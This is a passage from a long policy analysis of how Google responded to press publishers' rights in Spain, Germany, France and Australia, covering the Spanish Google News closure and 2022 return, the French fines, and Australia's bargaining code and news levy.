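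A fourth study, *Digital news consumption and copyright intervention* (Majó-Vázquez, Cardenal and Gonzalez-Bailon, 2017), measured reach, the number of people who visit a site at all. It found that the law had no discernible effect on reach but that news consumption became more fragmented. This does not contradict the other studies, because a newspaper can keep the same number of readers while each of them visits less often. It does count against any claim that the closure cost Spanish news sites most of their readers.

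There is good evidence that expansion outweighed substitution for small publishers. For the largest publishers the two effects were about equal, and nobody has a reliable figure for the total loss to Spanish news sites.

### What publishers might have earned instead

The studies by Athey and colleagues, Calzada and Gil, and NERA all end by May 2015, while Google News stayed closed until June 2022. Readers may have found other routes to the same newspapers during those years, and Google's Discover feed eventually offered one. Some small sites may also have closed for lack of readers, which a study of a few months would miss.

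Page views also do not show how the closure affected journalism. It may have rewarded original reporting by sending readers back to the larger newspapers, if small sites mostly rewrote other newspapers' stories. But if small sites did their own reporting, the closure made that work harder to fund. Athey and colleagues raise both possibilities and say they cannot tell from their data which is correct. The findings also come from a service that showed a headline and a line or two of text, and readers may have much less reason to click when a chatbot answers their question in full.

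No study could observe what publishers would have earned if Google had stayed and paid the fee, so any comparison with their losses is rough. CEDRO later charged about €292 per million clicks. At that rate, Google would have had to send Spanish sites about 34 billion clicks a year for the fee to match the €10 million that NERA's consultants thought publishers were losing. Google News was sending about 12 billion a year to news sites worldwide. CEDRO might have asked for a higher rate in 2015, and AEEPP had every reason to welcome a high estimate of the loss, but both figures would have to be badly wrong for the fee to have been worth more to publishers as a group than the traffic.

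### Who had reason to give way

Because visits fell after the closure, some of the publishers parliament had meant to help had a reason to want Google News back and to ask for a different law. According to Calzada and Gil's draft, AEDE and other associations urged the government to negotiate a solution with Google. Some large AEDE members even announced that they would give up any payment, although Article 32.2 did not allow this.

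But the closure hurt small outlets most, many of which had opposed the fee from the start and had little influence over the government. AEDE's large newspapers, which had campaigned for the law, probably lost much less. A company that leaves a market cannot easily choose which publishers it hurts, so leaving is a less effective way to get a law changed.

Because Spanish law barred publishers from waiving payment, they also had no quick way to regain lost readers. In Germany, Axel Springer ended its losses after two weeks by granting Google a free licence. A Spanish publisher that wanted to do the same had to wait for parliament to change the law.

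## Why Google News returned to Spain in 2022

In November 2021 the Spanish government, without waiting for parliament, issued a decree that replaced the unwaivable fee with the press publishers' right from Article 15 of the EU's copyright directive, and Google announced that Google News would return. The service reopened in June 2022, seven and a half years after it had closed.

### What Article 15 gives publishers

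Article 15 lets a newspaper authorise or forbid an online service to copy its articles and show them to the public. The text, which IPPT's *Article 15* reproduces in full, gives this right to publishers established in an EU member state. They can use it against "information society service providers", a category that includes aggregators, search engines and social networks, and perhaps chatbots. The right lasts two years from the 1 January after publication, so protection for an article from March 2022 lasted until the end of 2024. Aggregators mostly show recent news, so publishers lose little from the short term. Publishers must give the articles' authors an "appropriate share" of what they earn from the right.

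The right does not cover links or very short extracts, so an aggregator can publish a list of links without a licence. To use longer extracts, it needs permission from the publisher, who can sell it, give it away or refuse it. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who specialised in copyright, told Owen (2022) that the new right was "at least waivable".

Article 15 gives publishers more power than Spain's old fee did to keep their text off an aggregator, but it does less for publishers that want the law to guarantee a payment.

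### How Spain wrote it into law

Member states had until 7 June 2021 to put the directive into national law, according to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright and related rights*. Spain missed the deadline. The government then used a royal decree-law, an instrument for urgent cases that takes effect before Congress votes on it. The decree also covers several other overdue directives, including ones on covered bonds and clean vehicles (BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 24/2021* (2021)). In its preamble, the government blamed the delays on the repeated elections of 2019 and the pandemic, and justified the urgency by the risk of EU fines. In February 2021 the EU's Court of Justice had ordered Spain to pay €15 million, plus a further penalty, for being late with a directive on police data. Congress approved the decree, and the official gazette published the approval on 11 December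 (BOE's *Acuerdo de convalidación del Real Decreto-ley 24/2021* (2021)).

The decree rewrote Article 32.2 and added a long Article 129 bis.

| | Old rule, January 2015 to 3 November 2021 | New rule, from 4 November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an aggregator may show an extract | The law, which allowed it in advance | The publisher |
| Can the use be free? | No | Yes, if the publisher agrees |
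| Who negotiates | A collecting society | The publisher, or a collecting society if the publisher prefers |
| Which extracts | "Non-significant fragments" | Any text beyond isolated words and very short or insignificant extracts |
| Whose content | Any regularly updated site that informs, shapes opinion or entertains | Press publishers and news agencies, but not scientific journals or blogs without a publisher's editorial control |

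Spain added protections for publishers that Article 15 does not contain. Both sides must negotiate in good faith, the service must explain how it ranks content, and it may not tie the licence to unrelated contracts. Spain's exemption for very short extracts is also narrower, applying only if the use does not harm publishers' investments or make the right ineffective. The directive's preamble mentions harm to investments only as a reason for the exemption, but Spain made the absence of such harm a condition. A line of 70 characters, which the Madrid court treated as loose words under the old law, might therefore need a licence under the new one.

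Spain's new law was in some ways harder on aggregators, because it let publishers refuse the use of their content, which they could not do before, and exposed more of Google's services to claims. But it also let publishers agree to a price of zero, which was the important improvement for Google.

### The reopening

Google had been preparing its return for about a year. From the last quarter of 2020, it signed contracts with individual Spanish publishers for News Showcase, a programme that pays them to select and present articles in panels inside Google News and Discover. In the early contracts, the parties acknowledged that the terms conflicted with Article 32.2 and agreed that they would take effect only once Spain repealed it. The CNMC later examined the contracts in a competition case and counted 34 that Google amended after the repeal.

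The gazette published the decree on 3 November 2021, and Google announced the same day that Google News would return to Spain. Clemares (2021) credited the decree in *Google News to return to Spain* and promised to reopen the service "early next year". He added that Google would seek agreements with publishers to cover their new rights.

Google News reopened in Spain on 22 June 2022, later than planned. Google had sent a draft licence for the new right to the media group Prisa, which owns El País, only the day before, and it signed its first such licences with Spanish publishers in July. It could reopen without signed licences because, as the CNMC found, Google shows a publisher's content unless the publisher's site instructs it not to. Under the new law, unlike the old one, only publishers who objected could bring claims against Google.

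News Showcase opened in Spain on 22 September 2022 with more than 140 publications from 60 publishers, according to Google's *News Showcase is launching in Spain*. The publications included El País and ABC, two of the newspapers whose association had campaigned for the 2014 fee.

### What publishers were paid

Google now paid Spanish publishers under two kinds of contract. Showcase contracts paid a fixed monthly sum for producing panels and, in some cases, for letting readers open a few paywalled articles. Extended News Previews contracts paid a yearly lump sum for the use of protected extracts across Google's services. The CNMC blacked out the amounts in its public decision, but noted that the Showcase payment was usually considerably larger. Publishers with both contracts therefore usually earned much more from the new work they did for Showcase than from the snippets that Spain had tried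 to charge for in 2014.

Several publishers told the CNMC that Google would not negotiate the price of the snippet licence. Google wrote to Prisa that it offered the contract to comply formally with the law and could not adapt it for each publisher. Prisa signed in August 2022, partly because holding out would have delayed payment, and noted that it had previously earned nothing from Google's use of snippets. EFE, the state-owned news agency, considered the offer far too low and did not sign.

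CEDRO, the collecting society, complained to Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, in June 2021 that Google was using unfair Showcase terms to avoid the directive. In March 2023, the CNMC opened proceedings over whether Google may have abused its dominant position. A Google spokesperson replied that the company "works constructively with publishers" (Competition Policy International's *Spain's Antitrust Regulator Goes After Google*).

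The CNMC, which had favored freely negotiated contracts in 2014, now had evidence of how negotiations with Google went. In 2022 and 2023 Google's services supplied between 50% and 55% of visits to the Spanish news sites the CNMC surveyed, about twice as many as came directly. The CNMC objected that Google had not explained its prices and had paid nothing for the months between the decree and the signing of each contract. It also objected to clauses that sent disputes to arbitration in London, although the decree assigned them to Spain's Intellectual Property Commission. The early Showcase contracts let Google end the deal immediately if a publisher filed a complaint about Google's use of protected content.

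The CNMC closed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether Google had broken the law. In return, Google accepted 14 commitments that last five years and apply to all Spanish press publishers and news agencies. Publishers can claim payment backdated to 4 November 2021, and Google must review payments annually and may not make a publisher less visible for refusing an offer (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2026, *CNMC closes competition proceedings against Google after accepting binding commitments*).

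Google must also disclose how it calculates its offers. Leaving aside a supplement for use elsewhere in Europe, the factors it has to disclose imply roughly this formula:

payment = R × p × s

R is Google's advertising revenue from Search pages and Discover feeds that show protected content, p is the percentage of it that Google shares, and s is the publisher's share of all appearances of that content. With invented figures, if R is €50 million, p is 5% and s is 4%, the publisher receives €100,000 a year. This payment rises with the advertising Google sells around publishers' content, while CEDRO's old tariff rose with the number of readers Google sent to newspapers. Google News carries no advertising, so it adds nothing to R.

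### Did Spain give way?

Some evidence supports the view that Google won by closing the service and waiting until it got the law it wanted. The decree removed the ban on waivers, the feature Google had objected to in 2014. Some publishers had wanted Google back since the closure, and by 2021 there were at least 34 contracts under which publishers would be paid only after a repeal.

The timing suggests that pressure from Google News's closure did not end the fee. The government could have repealed it at any time, and a bill to do so had been before parliament since 2017. But the fee lasted almost seven years, until the EU's deadline had passed and Spain risked a fine.

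EU law explains the timing much better than the closure of Google News does. Article 15 of the EU copyright directive requires that publishers be able to forbid the use of all but very short extracts, while the old Spanish rule let aggregators use longer fragments without permission. Spain would have had to change that rule even if Google News had never closed. Google's behaviour also fits this explanation, since it started signing conditional contracts in Spain more than a year after the EU had adopted the directive, when it had good reason to expect a repeal.

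But Article 15 of the directive does not mention collecting societies, so Spain might have tried to create the new right and still require publishers to license it through CEDRO at a tariff. That would have fitted poorly with the directive, which lets rightholders license their works for free, and Google would probably have stayed away. If the closure influenced the Spanish government at all, it probably did so in the decision to make collective licensing optional, though the evidence for any influence is circumstantial.

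### Had Google changed its mind about paying?

In 2014 Google refused to pay news publishers any amount, but by 2022 it had clearly accepted paying them in some form. By that September it had Showcase deals with more than 1,700 publications worldwide, and the day before Google News reopened in Spain, it agreed to negotiate payments with publishers in France.

In its Spanish contracts, Google accepted paying publishers at prices it largely set, but it still objected to a compulsory collective fee like the one it had refused in 2014. Under the early Showcase contracts, publishers had to accept the Showcase fee and the traffic Google sent them as sufficient payment for their Article 15 rights across all Google products. Google dropped this clause in 2022 and began to pay for snippets separately. However, the snippet licences can be terminated if a new law makes Google pay more than the agreed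 price or puts a collective body in charge of the licence or the payments. Google would then generally stop using that publisher's protected content in all its services until it reached a new agreement.

Google also had much less to gain by staying away. The exit condition was C + P > B + L, and in 2014 L, the liability after leaving, had been zero. The new right also covers extracts in Search and Discover, so Google would owe publishers about the same whether Google News was open or shut. L was therefore close to C, the cost of the duty, and the two nearly cancelled out. P, the precedent cost, had also shrunk, because the directive already required every member state to create the same right. Google News was then worth reopening even if it brought Google only a little value in searches or goodwill.

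EU law therefore best explains the end of the fee. Google returned because the new rule allowed individual deals and because staying away no longer saved it much. The closure seems to have done little to change Spanish law.

The closure may have had more influence in Brussels, though this is speculation. When the EU drafted Article 15, legislators could compare Germany's waivable right with Spain's unwaivable fee, and they chose a rule much closer to Germany's. If the closure helped them decide, leaving Spain benefited Google across the EU, which is the kind of gain that P measures.

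### No legislature above the EU

Spain had to adopt the European directive anyway, so the government could abandon the fee without admitting that it had been a mistake or that Google had won. The change needed only a decree, and the risk of a fine gave the government a reason to act quickly.

A company that withdrew a product because of an EU law could not expect to return the way Google News did, since no higher legislature can replace EU law with a rule the company prefers. The EU would have to amend the law itself, which requires the agreement of the European Parliament and a majority of member states. A court could strike down the rule, as Poland asked the Court of Justice to do with Article 17 of the same copyright directive, but it could not write a new one.

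Google could also wait for the law to change, because it had kept its search and advertising business in Spain. A company that withdrew its main product would lose revenue and customers every year it waited.

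## Germany and France: the same company stayed

Spain's fee fell mainly on Google News, so Google could refuse it and keep its search business. Germany and France gave publishers a right that covered the search engine as well, and Google stayed in both countries. In Germany it got the snippets for free. It tried to get them for free in France too, but the competition authority ordered it to negotiate and later fined it a total of €750 million.

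### The German right and VG Media

Germany's press publishers' right took effect on 1 August 2013. Commercial search engines and similar services needed a publisher's permission to show parts of its articles, but not individual words or very short extracts, according to *Judgment in Case C-299/17* (2019), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on a later case. Publishers could charge for this permission or grant it for free.

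In 2013 Google told German publishers that they had to opt in to appear in Google News, and that opting in meant giving up any payment, as Nieman Lab reported. Some publishers refused and left their claims to VG Media, a collecting society for about 200 publishers, including Axel Springer. VG Media sued Google in June 2014.

On 1 October 2014, Google announced that it would show only headlines and links for major sites in the dispute, including Axel Springer's bild.de (*Google removes news snippets in Germany legal fight*, 2014). It made the change on 23 October. Publishers could get their snippets and thumbnails back by granting the rights for free, according to domain-b's *Axel Springer backtracks over content on Google from its articles* (2014). VG Media's publishers soon did so, but Axel Springer held out until 5 November, when it granted a free licence for Die Welt, Computer Bild, Sport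 Bild and Auto Bild, the four titles that International Business Times listed.

Axel Springer said its traffic from Google's search results fell by 40% in those two weeks, and its traffic from Google News by 80%. Both figures come from the company, which had a reason to publicise a large loss. Softpedia's *German Publisher Axel Springer Finally Agrees to Let Google Use Snippets* reported that the company presented the experiment as a way to document Google's abuse of a dominant position.

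International Business Times wrote that Axel Springer's total web traffic had fallen by 40%, which greatly overstates the damage. Calzada and Gil estimated that total visits to its sites fell by 8%. The two figures are compatible if the 40% drop applied only to visits from Google's search results and those made up about a fifth of the total, since 40% of 20% is 8%.

### Why a waivable right let Google stay for free

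Publishers may give in one by one even if they would all rather be paid. In this example, which uses invented numbers, two newspapers each decide whether to demand payment from Google. If both do, Google pays each €2 million. If only one does, it loses readers worth €4 million, and its rival gains €3 million. The table shows what the first newspaper gains or loses, in millions of euros.

| First newspaper | Rival demands payment | Rival licenses for free |
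|---|---|---|
| Demands payment | +2 | −4 |
| Licenses for free | +3 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the first newspaper does better by licensing for free. The rival faces the same choice, so both license for free and neither gets the €2 million.

The example assumes that Google would pay if both newspapers refused to grant a free licence. German publishers never refused together for long enough to test that assumption. If Google would instead have shown bare headlines for both newspapers indefinitely, a free licence would have been the best deal available.

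Google risked little under either assumption. Showing only headlines kept its search engine useful and reduced its legal exposure, while publishers that refused to license their content for free lost visits. Once they agreed, C, the cost of the duty, was zero. P, the precedent cost, was also close to zero, because Google had shown other governments that such a law need not lead to payment. Leaving would only have cost Google B, its earnings in Germany. In Spain, newspapers could not license their snippets for free even if they wanted to, so Google had nothing to gain by asking.

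The German right hurt some of Google's smaller competitors. The portals GMX, Web.de and T-Online received no free licence, and from August 2014 they cut back or closed their news services. Spain's CNMC had expected an unwaivable fee to protect the largest aggregators from new rivals. Germany's waivable right seems to have had a similar effect, because publishers could choose which aggregators to charge, and losing Google would have harmed them most.

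### The law that Germany forgot to notify

VG Media's lawsuit eventually showed that Google had never needed the free licences. EU law required member states to notify the European Commission of draft "technical regulations", including rules aimed specifically at online services, and Germany had not notified it of the draft law creating the publishers' right. In 2017, the Berlin court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the publishers' right was such a regulation.

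On 12 September 2019, the court ruled that the right was a rule on online services, because its main aim was to protect publishers against online search engines. Germany should therefore have notified the draft. Because it had not, a private party such as Google could ask national courts to disregard the right.

Bo Vesterdorf, a former president of the EU's second-highest court, had argued in 2015 that both the German and Spanish laws had this flaw, according to The IPKat (2019), an intellectual property blog. A Madrid court nevertheless upheld the Spanish fee in 2021.

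The ruling does not explain why Google stayed in Germany in 2014. Dunya News' *Germany's top publisher bows to Google in news licensing row* reported that Google removed the snippets to limit its liability, so the company evidently took the law seriously. By the time of the ruling, the EU had adopted Article 15 of its copyright directive, and France had written it into national law.

### Google repeats its offer in France

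The French law of 24 July 2019 took effect that October. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture* (Laugier, 2026), a report for the French Senate, explains that publishers and platforms negotiate a payment, which is either based on the revenue from using the content or a lump sum. They must consider, among other things, what the publisher invests and how much it contributes to political and general news. Platforms must give publishers the data they need to assess the payment.

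Google responded much as it had in Germany, saying it would stop showing extracts, photographs and videos in Search, Google News and Discover unless publishers let it use them for free. The law was meant to bring publishers money, but so far the vast majority had granted Google free licences. *Related rights*, a notice from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, adds that these licences allowed Google to show more content than before.

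In November 2019, publishers' associations and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) complained to the authority that Google was abusing a dominant position.

### The order of April 2020

The authority found that Google had about 90% of the French search market and was therefore probably dominant. It identified three likely abuses, which the Autorité de la concurrence's *on requests for interim measures* (2020) summarises:

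- Google had imposed unfair terms by avoiding any negotiation or payment.
- It had offered every publisher the same price of zero, although their content and circumstances differed.
- It had used its dominance to circumvent the law, by turning the option of a free licence into a general rule, withholding data and assuming that it could show full headlines without permission.

The authority objected to a dominant company imposing free licences on all publishers when they had no real choice. It did not say that free licences were illegal. Search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the traffic that 32 titles received from other sites. The complainants provided these figures, but Google did not dispute them.

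The authority also reasoned that publishers would lose visits and revenue even if Google downgraded all of them together. This is less certain, because Athey and colleagues found no clear loss of page views at the 20 largest publishers after Google News closed in Spain. But Spanish newspapers kept their ordinary search listings, while Google's French offer also applied to search, so French publishers probably had more to lose.

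On 9 April 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith with any publisher or agency that asked. Google had to make an offer within three months, and the offer had to cover the period since October 2019. During the talks, Google had to keep showing extracts and photographs in the way each publisher chose, and could not let the talks affect how it indexed or ranked that material.

Because Google had to keep showing publishers' content, a publisher could now ask for money without losing its snippets. In the example above, a newspaper that was the only one to demand payment would no longer lose €4 million to its rival, so it would have little reason to license for free.

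The order was unusual. According to a commentary on PYMNTS, regulators had traditionally been reluctant to use competition law to set the terms on which companies deal with each other. The authority had also acted before making a final decision on whether Google had broken the law. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order in October 2020, adding that Google could still improve its services if this did not harm the publishers in the talks. Under that condition, Google would have found it hard to defend closing Google News in France during the talks.

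### The €500 million fine

Google did negotiate, but according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies* (2021), it steered the talks towards News Showcase, the programme it later used in Spain, and put no separate price on the snippets it already showed. The magazine L'Express said that Google gave it no formula or data to support the offer.

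Google also limited what it would pay for. It excluded titles that weren't officially certified as political and general news, although by its own estimates it earned more direct revenue from their content than from that of certified titles. It refused to pay news agencies for material that appeared in newspapers. It based its offers only on advertising revenue from search pages that displayed press content. The authority wanted it to count indirect revenue too, because news attracts users and gives Google data about them.

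In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying the April 2020 order and called its conduct a deliberate strategy. Google had by then signed an agreement with APIG, a large newspaper association, but the authority did not accept this as proof of good faith, because the publishers had negotiated from a weaker position. It also threatened penalties of up to €900,000 a day, or almost €330 million over a full year, if Google delayed a proper offer.

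Google settled the main case in June 2022 with commitments lasting five years. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité accepts Google's commitments to create a framework for negotiating*, Google agreed to negotiate about snippets separately from Showcase and to share data under an independent trustee's supervision. If the parties could not agree on a price, publishers could ask arbitrators to set one and have Google pay the arbitrators' fees. Google also dropped its appeal against the fine. The authority closed the case without a final ruling on whether Google's 2019 offer had been an abuse.

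### The €250 million fine and Bard

In March 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence fined Google another €250 million for breaking four of its seven commitments and failing to cooperate with the trustee. Much of the dispute was again about money, according to the authority's *Related rights* notice. Google did not explain its offers clearly, and it gave only marginal weight to indirect revenue, which the authority considered the largest part of what Google earned from press content. Google also set a minimum threshold below which a publication received nothing.

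The fine also concerned Bard, the chatbot Google launched in France in July 2023 and later renamed Gemini. Google had used publishers' content to train the underlying model, and Bard drew on Google Search to answer users' questions. Google did not tell the publishers or the authority.

Until 28 September 2023, publishers also had no way to keep their content out of Bard without blocking Google's crawling altogether, which would have affected their place in Search, Discover and Google News. Google then introduced a separate control, Google-Extended. The authority objected to the earlier arrangement because it tied the AI product to services that publishers could not do without, and so weakened their position in the payment talks.

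The Autorité de la concurrence left open whether the press publishers' right covers an AI service's use of articles. It found that Google had broken its promises either way, by failing to inform publishers and by linking Bard to search. Google did not contest the facts and settled.

### Why Google did not leave France

As in Spain after the 2021 reform, closing Google News alone would have saved Google little. To escape the duty by leaving, Google would have had to close its search engine in a country where it handled about nine out of ten searches. B was therefore far larger than for Google News in Spain.

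Google would still have owed the fines if it had left, because they were for past conduct. In the exit condition, C + P > B + L, such a fine adds the same amount to C, the cost of staying, and to L, the liability after leaving, so it gives no reason to leave. The threat of further penalties made refusing to negotiate more expensive, but Google could avoid those penalties by making a proper offer.

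Google probably negotiated with precedent in mind, because other EU countries had to create the same right and could copy any method of calculating payment that France established. This may explain why Google fought so hard over indirect revenue. The formula it accepted in Spain in 2025 still started from advertising on the pages that showed publishers' content.

### What French publishers received

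Neither Google nor the publishers disclose the total. The Sénat's *Renforcer l'effectivité des droits voisins des éditeurs et des agences de presse* (2026), a summary of Laugier's report, cites Google as saying that it has more than 500 agreements covering nearly 450 publications, and that they cost it roughly as much each year as the state spends on direct aid to the press.

The best public figures come from the DVP, a collecting society that represents about 55% of the publishing market. It collected €56.3 million between 2023 and 2025, including €21.4 million in 2025, but these sums are not broken down by platform. If publishers outside the DVP earned at the same rate, the total for 2025 would be about €39 million, or 2.4% of the €1.6 billion that the French press earned from advertising that year. This is a rough estimate, because some large newspapers negotiate separately and may have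 done better.

Google's fines were therefore about 13 times what the DVP collected from all platforms in three years. Blick's *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient* (2026) reported that the press received none of the money from the fines. A journalists' union complained that many reporters had not yet received any of the share the law promised them.

### The French law of November 2026

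Meta, the owner of Facebook, found another way to pay less by partially withdrawing from news. It signed an agreement with APIG in 2021, but later closed its Facebook News service and cut its offer from about €20 million to about €4 million, according to press reports cited by the Sénat. The withdrawal left French publishers with a much weaker claim. In July 2026 the competition authority ordered Meta to resume talks in good faith without changing how it displayed press content, Clubic's *Droits voisins* (2026) reported. The Paris Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenges in October.

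By then, competition cases had taken years, and the French parliament was working on a faster procedure. Italy already let its communications regulator set the payment when a publisher and a platform could not agree. The National Assembly, France's lower house, adopted a bill with a similar power on 26 March 2026. On 12 May, the EU's Court of Justice accepted the Italian arrangement in a case brought by Meta. The Sénat considered that this ruling made the French bill legally more secure. France also notified its bill to the Commission, a step Germany had missed (Satellifacts' *PPL Droits voisins* (2026)).

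Parliament adopted the law on 19 November 2026, and the official journal published it eight days later. Arcom, the French media regulator, can now demand data from platforms and fine them up to 1% of their worldwide turnover if they refuse. It can also set the payment itself, according to *Droits voisins* (Boero, 2026). In the version that the Senate's committee examined in June, if the two sides did not agree within three months, the dispute could be referred to Arcom, which would then have two months to decide.

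The law also forbids platforms from making a publisher less visible during negotiations. The competition authority had imposed a similar duty on Google, but only after finding that Google was probably dominant. The new ban requires no such finding, so it could also bind platforms with much smaller market shares.

The wider dispute continued in August 2026, when APIG complained to the competition authority about the AI summaries that Google had just introduced in its French search results. APIG wanted the authority to order Google to negotiate and draw up a payment plan, as the authority had ordered Meta to do in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Google announced that it had changed how it pays the press, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026). In November, France's culture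 ministry was defending publishers' payments before the EU's Court of Justice (Rees, 2026, *La France au secours des éditeurs de presse devant la justice européenne*).

### One company under three sets of rules

The rules in the three countries differed much more than Google's share of the search market did. Google had more than 90% of the market in Germany, about 90% in France and, according to Hirche (2014), more than 95% in Spain.

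| | Spain, 2014 | Germany, 2013 | France, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could publishers license for free? | No | Yes | Yes, but Google could not impose this on all of them |
| Did the rule cover Google Search? | Mostly not, though the exemption was narrow | Yes | Yes |
| Could Google show less to avoid paying? | Unclear at the time | Yes, by showing bare headlines | Not during talks, after the 2020 order |
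| What did Google do? | Closed Google News | Obtained free licences | Paid, after an order and a fine |

In each country, Google chose the cheapest option the rules allowed. Spain banned free licences and Germany did not, which explains much of the difference between the two. France also allowed free licences, but Google paid there because the competition authority stopped it from using the removal of snippets as a threat, and it had too much to lose by closing its search engine.

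The comparison cannot show what Google would have done if Spain's unwaivable fee had clearly covered search. Google might have paid to protect its main business, or removed Spanish newspapers from its results. A competition authority might have tried to stop the removal. The French order relied on Google's probable dominance, so an AI developer with many competitors would be harder to restrain in this way, and could still offer publishers the choice that Google gave them in Germany.

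## Australia and Canada: threats, news blocks and negotiated exemptions

France's competition authority made Google keep showing news while it negotiated. Australia and Canada passed laws to force similar negotiations, but neither country required platforms to carry news. Google threatened to leave Australia and to drop news in Canada, then paid publishers in both countries. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocked news in Australia for about a week in 2021 and has blocked it in Canada since August 2023.

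### Australia's bargaining code

In 2021 Australia became the first country to pass a law compelling platforms to negotiate with publishers, according to PPC Land's *Australia's news tax on Google and Meta* (2026). The law, the News Media Bargaining Code, grew out of an inquiry by the competition regulator, the ACCC. It had found that publishers depended on Google and Facebook much more than either company depended on any one publisher. The code did not rest on copyright, so publishers could ask for money for links as well as for extracts. It works in stages:

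1. The treasurer designates a platform's service, such as Google Search.
2. A registered news business can then ask for payment, and both sides must negotiate in good faith.
3. If they cannot agree, they go to mediation and then to arbitration.
4. Each side submits one final offer, and the arbitrators choose between the two. They can depart from both offers only if neither is in the public interest.

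The last stage, final-offer arbitration, discourages extreme demands. Suppose the arbitrators think A$30 million is fair. If the publisher asks for A$100 million and the platform offers A$20 million, the arbitrators will pick A$20 million because it is closer. The publisher would have won by asking for A$39 million. Similarly, a platform that offered nothing would probably lose to any reasonable demand.

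A designated platform that refused to take part risked a fine of up to 10% of its Australian turnover. It could not drop just one expensive publisher, because the code restricted favouring some publishers over others. But it would owe nothing if it dropped Australian news altogether.

### Google's threat to close its search engine

On 22 January 2021 Mel Silva, the head of Google in Australia, told a Senate committee that Google would have to stop offering its search engine in the country if the bill passed unchanged. She objected to paying for links and to an arbitration process whose cost Google could not predict. Prime Minister Scott Morrison replied that Australia did not respond to threats. Microsoft then backed the bill and offered its search engine, Bing, as a replacement.

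Google took in about A$4.3 billion from Australian advertising in 2019. If a quarter of that was profit, B, the service's earnings, was more than A$1 billion a year. Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC, later estimated that all the deals Google and Facebook signed were worth more than A$200 million a year, so C, the cost of the duty, was probably less than a fifth of B. Leaving would have made sense only if P, the precedent cost, was at least about A$800 million a year.

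That figure could make sense for a company that expected many governments to make the same demand, and Canada did copy the Australian model two years later. But leaving would also have given Bing Google's Australian users, whose searches Microsoft could have used to improve its product. The threat looks more like a bargaining tactic than a plan to leave. Within four weeks, Google had reached deals with the broadcaster Seven West Media and with News Corp, whose agreement also covered newspapers in Britain and the United States.

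### Facebook's week without news

Facebook had less to lose by withdrawing, because it could remove news and keep everything else. On 18 February 2021 it stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news and hid Australian publishers' posts from users abroad. It also blocked the pages of health departments, charities and the weather bureau. Facebook called this a mistake. Former employees later alleged that the company had blocked too much on purpose, which it denied.

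Five days later, the government and Facebook agreed on changes to the bill. Before designating a platform, the treasurer would have to give it a month's notice and consider whether its commercial deals had already contributed significantly to Australian news. The changes also added the mediation stage and let a platform agree on different terms with different publishers. Parliament passed the amended bill on 25 February, and Facebook began restoring news.

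The government pointed out that it had kept final-offer arbitration. Facebook stressed that it could still decide whether to carry news and would not automatically face forced negotiation. Facebook had the stronger case, because a platform could now avoid designation by paying enough publishers it chose itself. No treasurer designated Google or Facebook in the years that followed, so no arbitrator set a price.

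The companies did pay, however, and by late 2022 a Treasury review had counted more than 30 agreements. PPC Land describes them as mainly deals between Google and large outlets such as News Corp and Nine. Facebook refused to make a deal with SBS, a public broadcaster. The prospect of arbitration therefore raised a good deal of money, but the platforms decided who received it. An analysis of the law that followed, by the Sydney university UTS (2026), repeats this criticism.

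On 1 March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, saying that news made up less than 3% of what people around the world saw in their Facebook feeds. The treasurer could have designated Meta in response, but Meta had already been blocking news in Canada for seven months, and Australia had good reason to expect a similar block.

### A charge on platforms with or without news

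In December 2024 the government announced the News Bargaining Incentive, a levy that large platforms now owe whether or not they carry news. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026 at a rate of 2.75%, according to a law firm's summary, JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026). The rate had been 2.25% in April, according to Fahey's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026), and 2.5%, the figure The Next Web reported, earlier in August. In *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, opposition senator Sarah Henderson credits her side with the last increase. At the final rate, a platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising owes A$27.5 million, or can offset the full amount with about A$18.3 million in deals with large publishers.

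Refusing to deal with large publishers would therefore cost this platform only about A$9 million a year more than paying them. A company that dislikes the precedent of paying for news, or the work of negotiating with at least eight publishers, might prefer the levy. UTS considers both outcomes possible, as well as a mixture. The government passes any levy money to the news industry. A tenth goes to the national news agency and grants for very small outlets, and registered publishers share the rest according to how many editorial staff they employ.

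Large publishers had some influence over the terms. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reported that in early August the government lowered the limit on how much of a platform's bill a deal with any one outlet could cover, from 25% to 17%, then restored it to 25% after Nine and News Corp objected. Publishers with platform deals can also claim from the fund, and UTS found nothing in the legislation to stop this "double-dipping".

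A platform would gain little by leaving now. The levy commenced on 27 August 2026 but applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian tax office's page *News bargaining incentive*. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first bill covers advertising sold since 1 January 2025. Such a company would apparently still have owed the levy for 2025 even if it had left on the day the levy commenced. This adds to L, the liability that remains after leaving.

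Platforms may instead be able to avoid the levy by changing their products. The levy covers search engines with more than 10 million monthly Australian users and social networks with more than 5 million. It excludes search services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, but JWS notes that a search engine that merely uses a model to summarise results is still covered. ChatGPT is therefore probably outside the levy, while Google Search with AI summaries is inside it. As Google answers more searches with a language model, it could argue that its search engine qualifies for the exclusion. The tax office can disregard schemes whose main purpose or principal effect is to reduce the charge, but Google has many other reasons to make that change.

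A social network that carries no news pays the levy at the same rate as one that does, which doesn't fit well with the justification given by Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer. In an interview published by Treasury Ministers (2026), he said that technology companies should compensate news producers "if they're using news", and that the government had chosen advertising revenue as the base to target the part of the business that uses it. The levy is easier to defend as an advertising tax that funds journalism, with a discount for companies that fund journalism directly. UTS's media centre had argued for a plain tax of this kind that didn't require deals.

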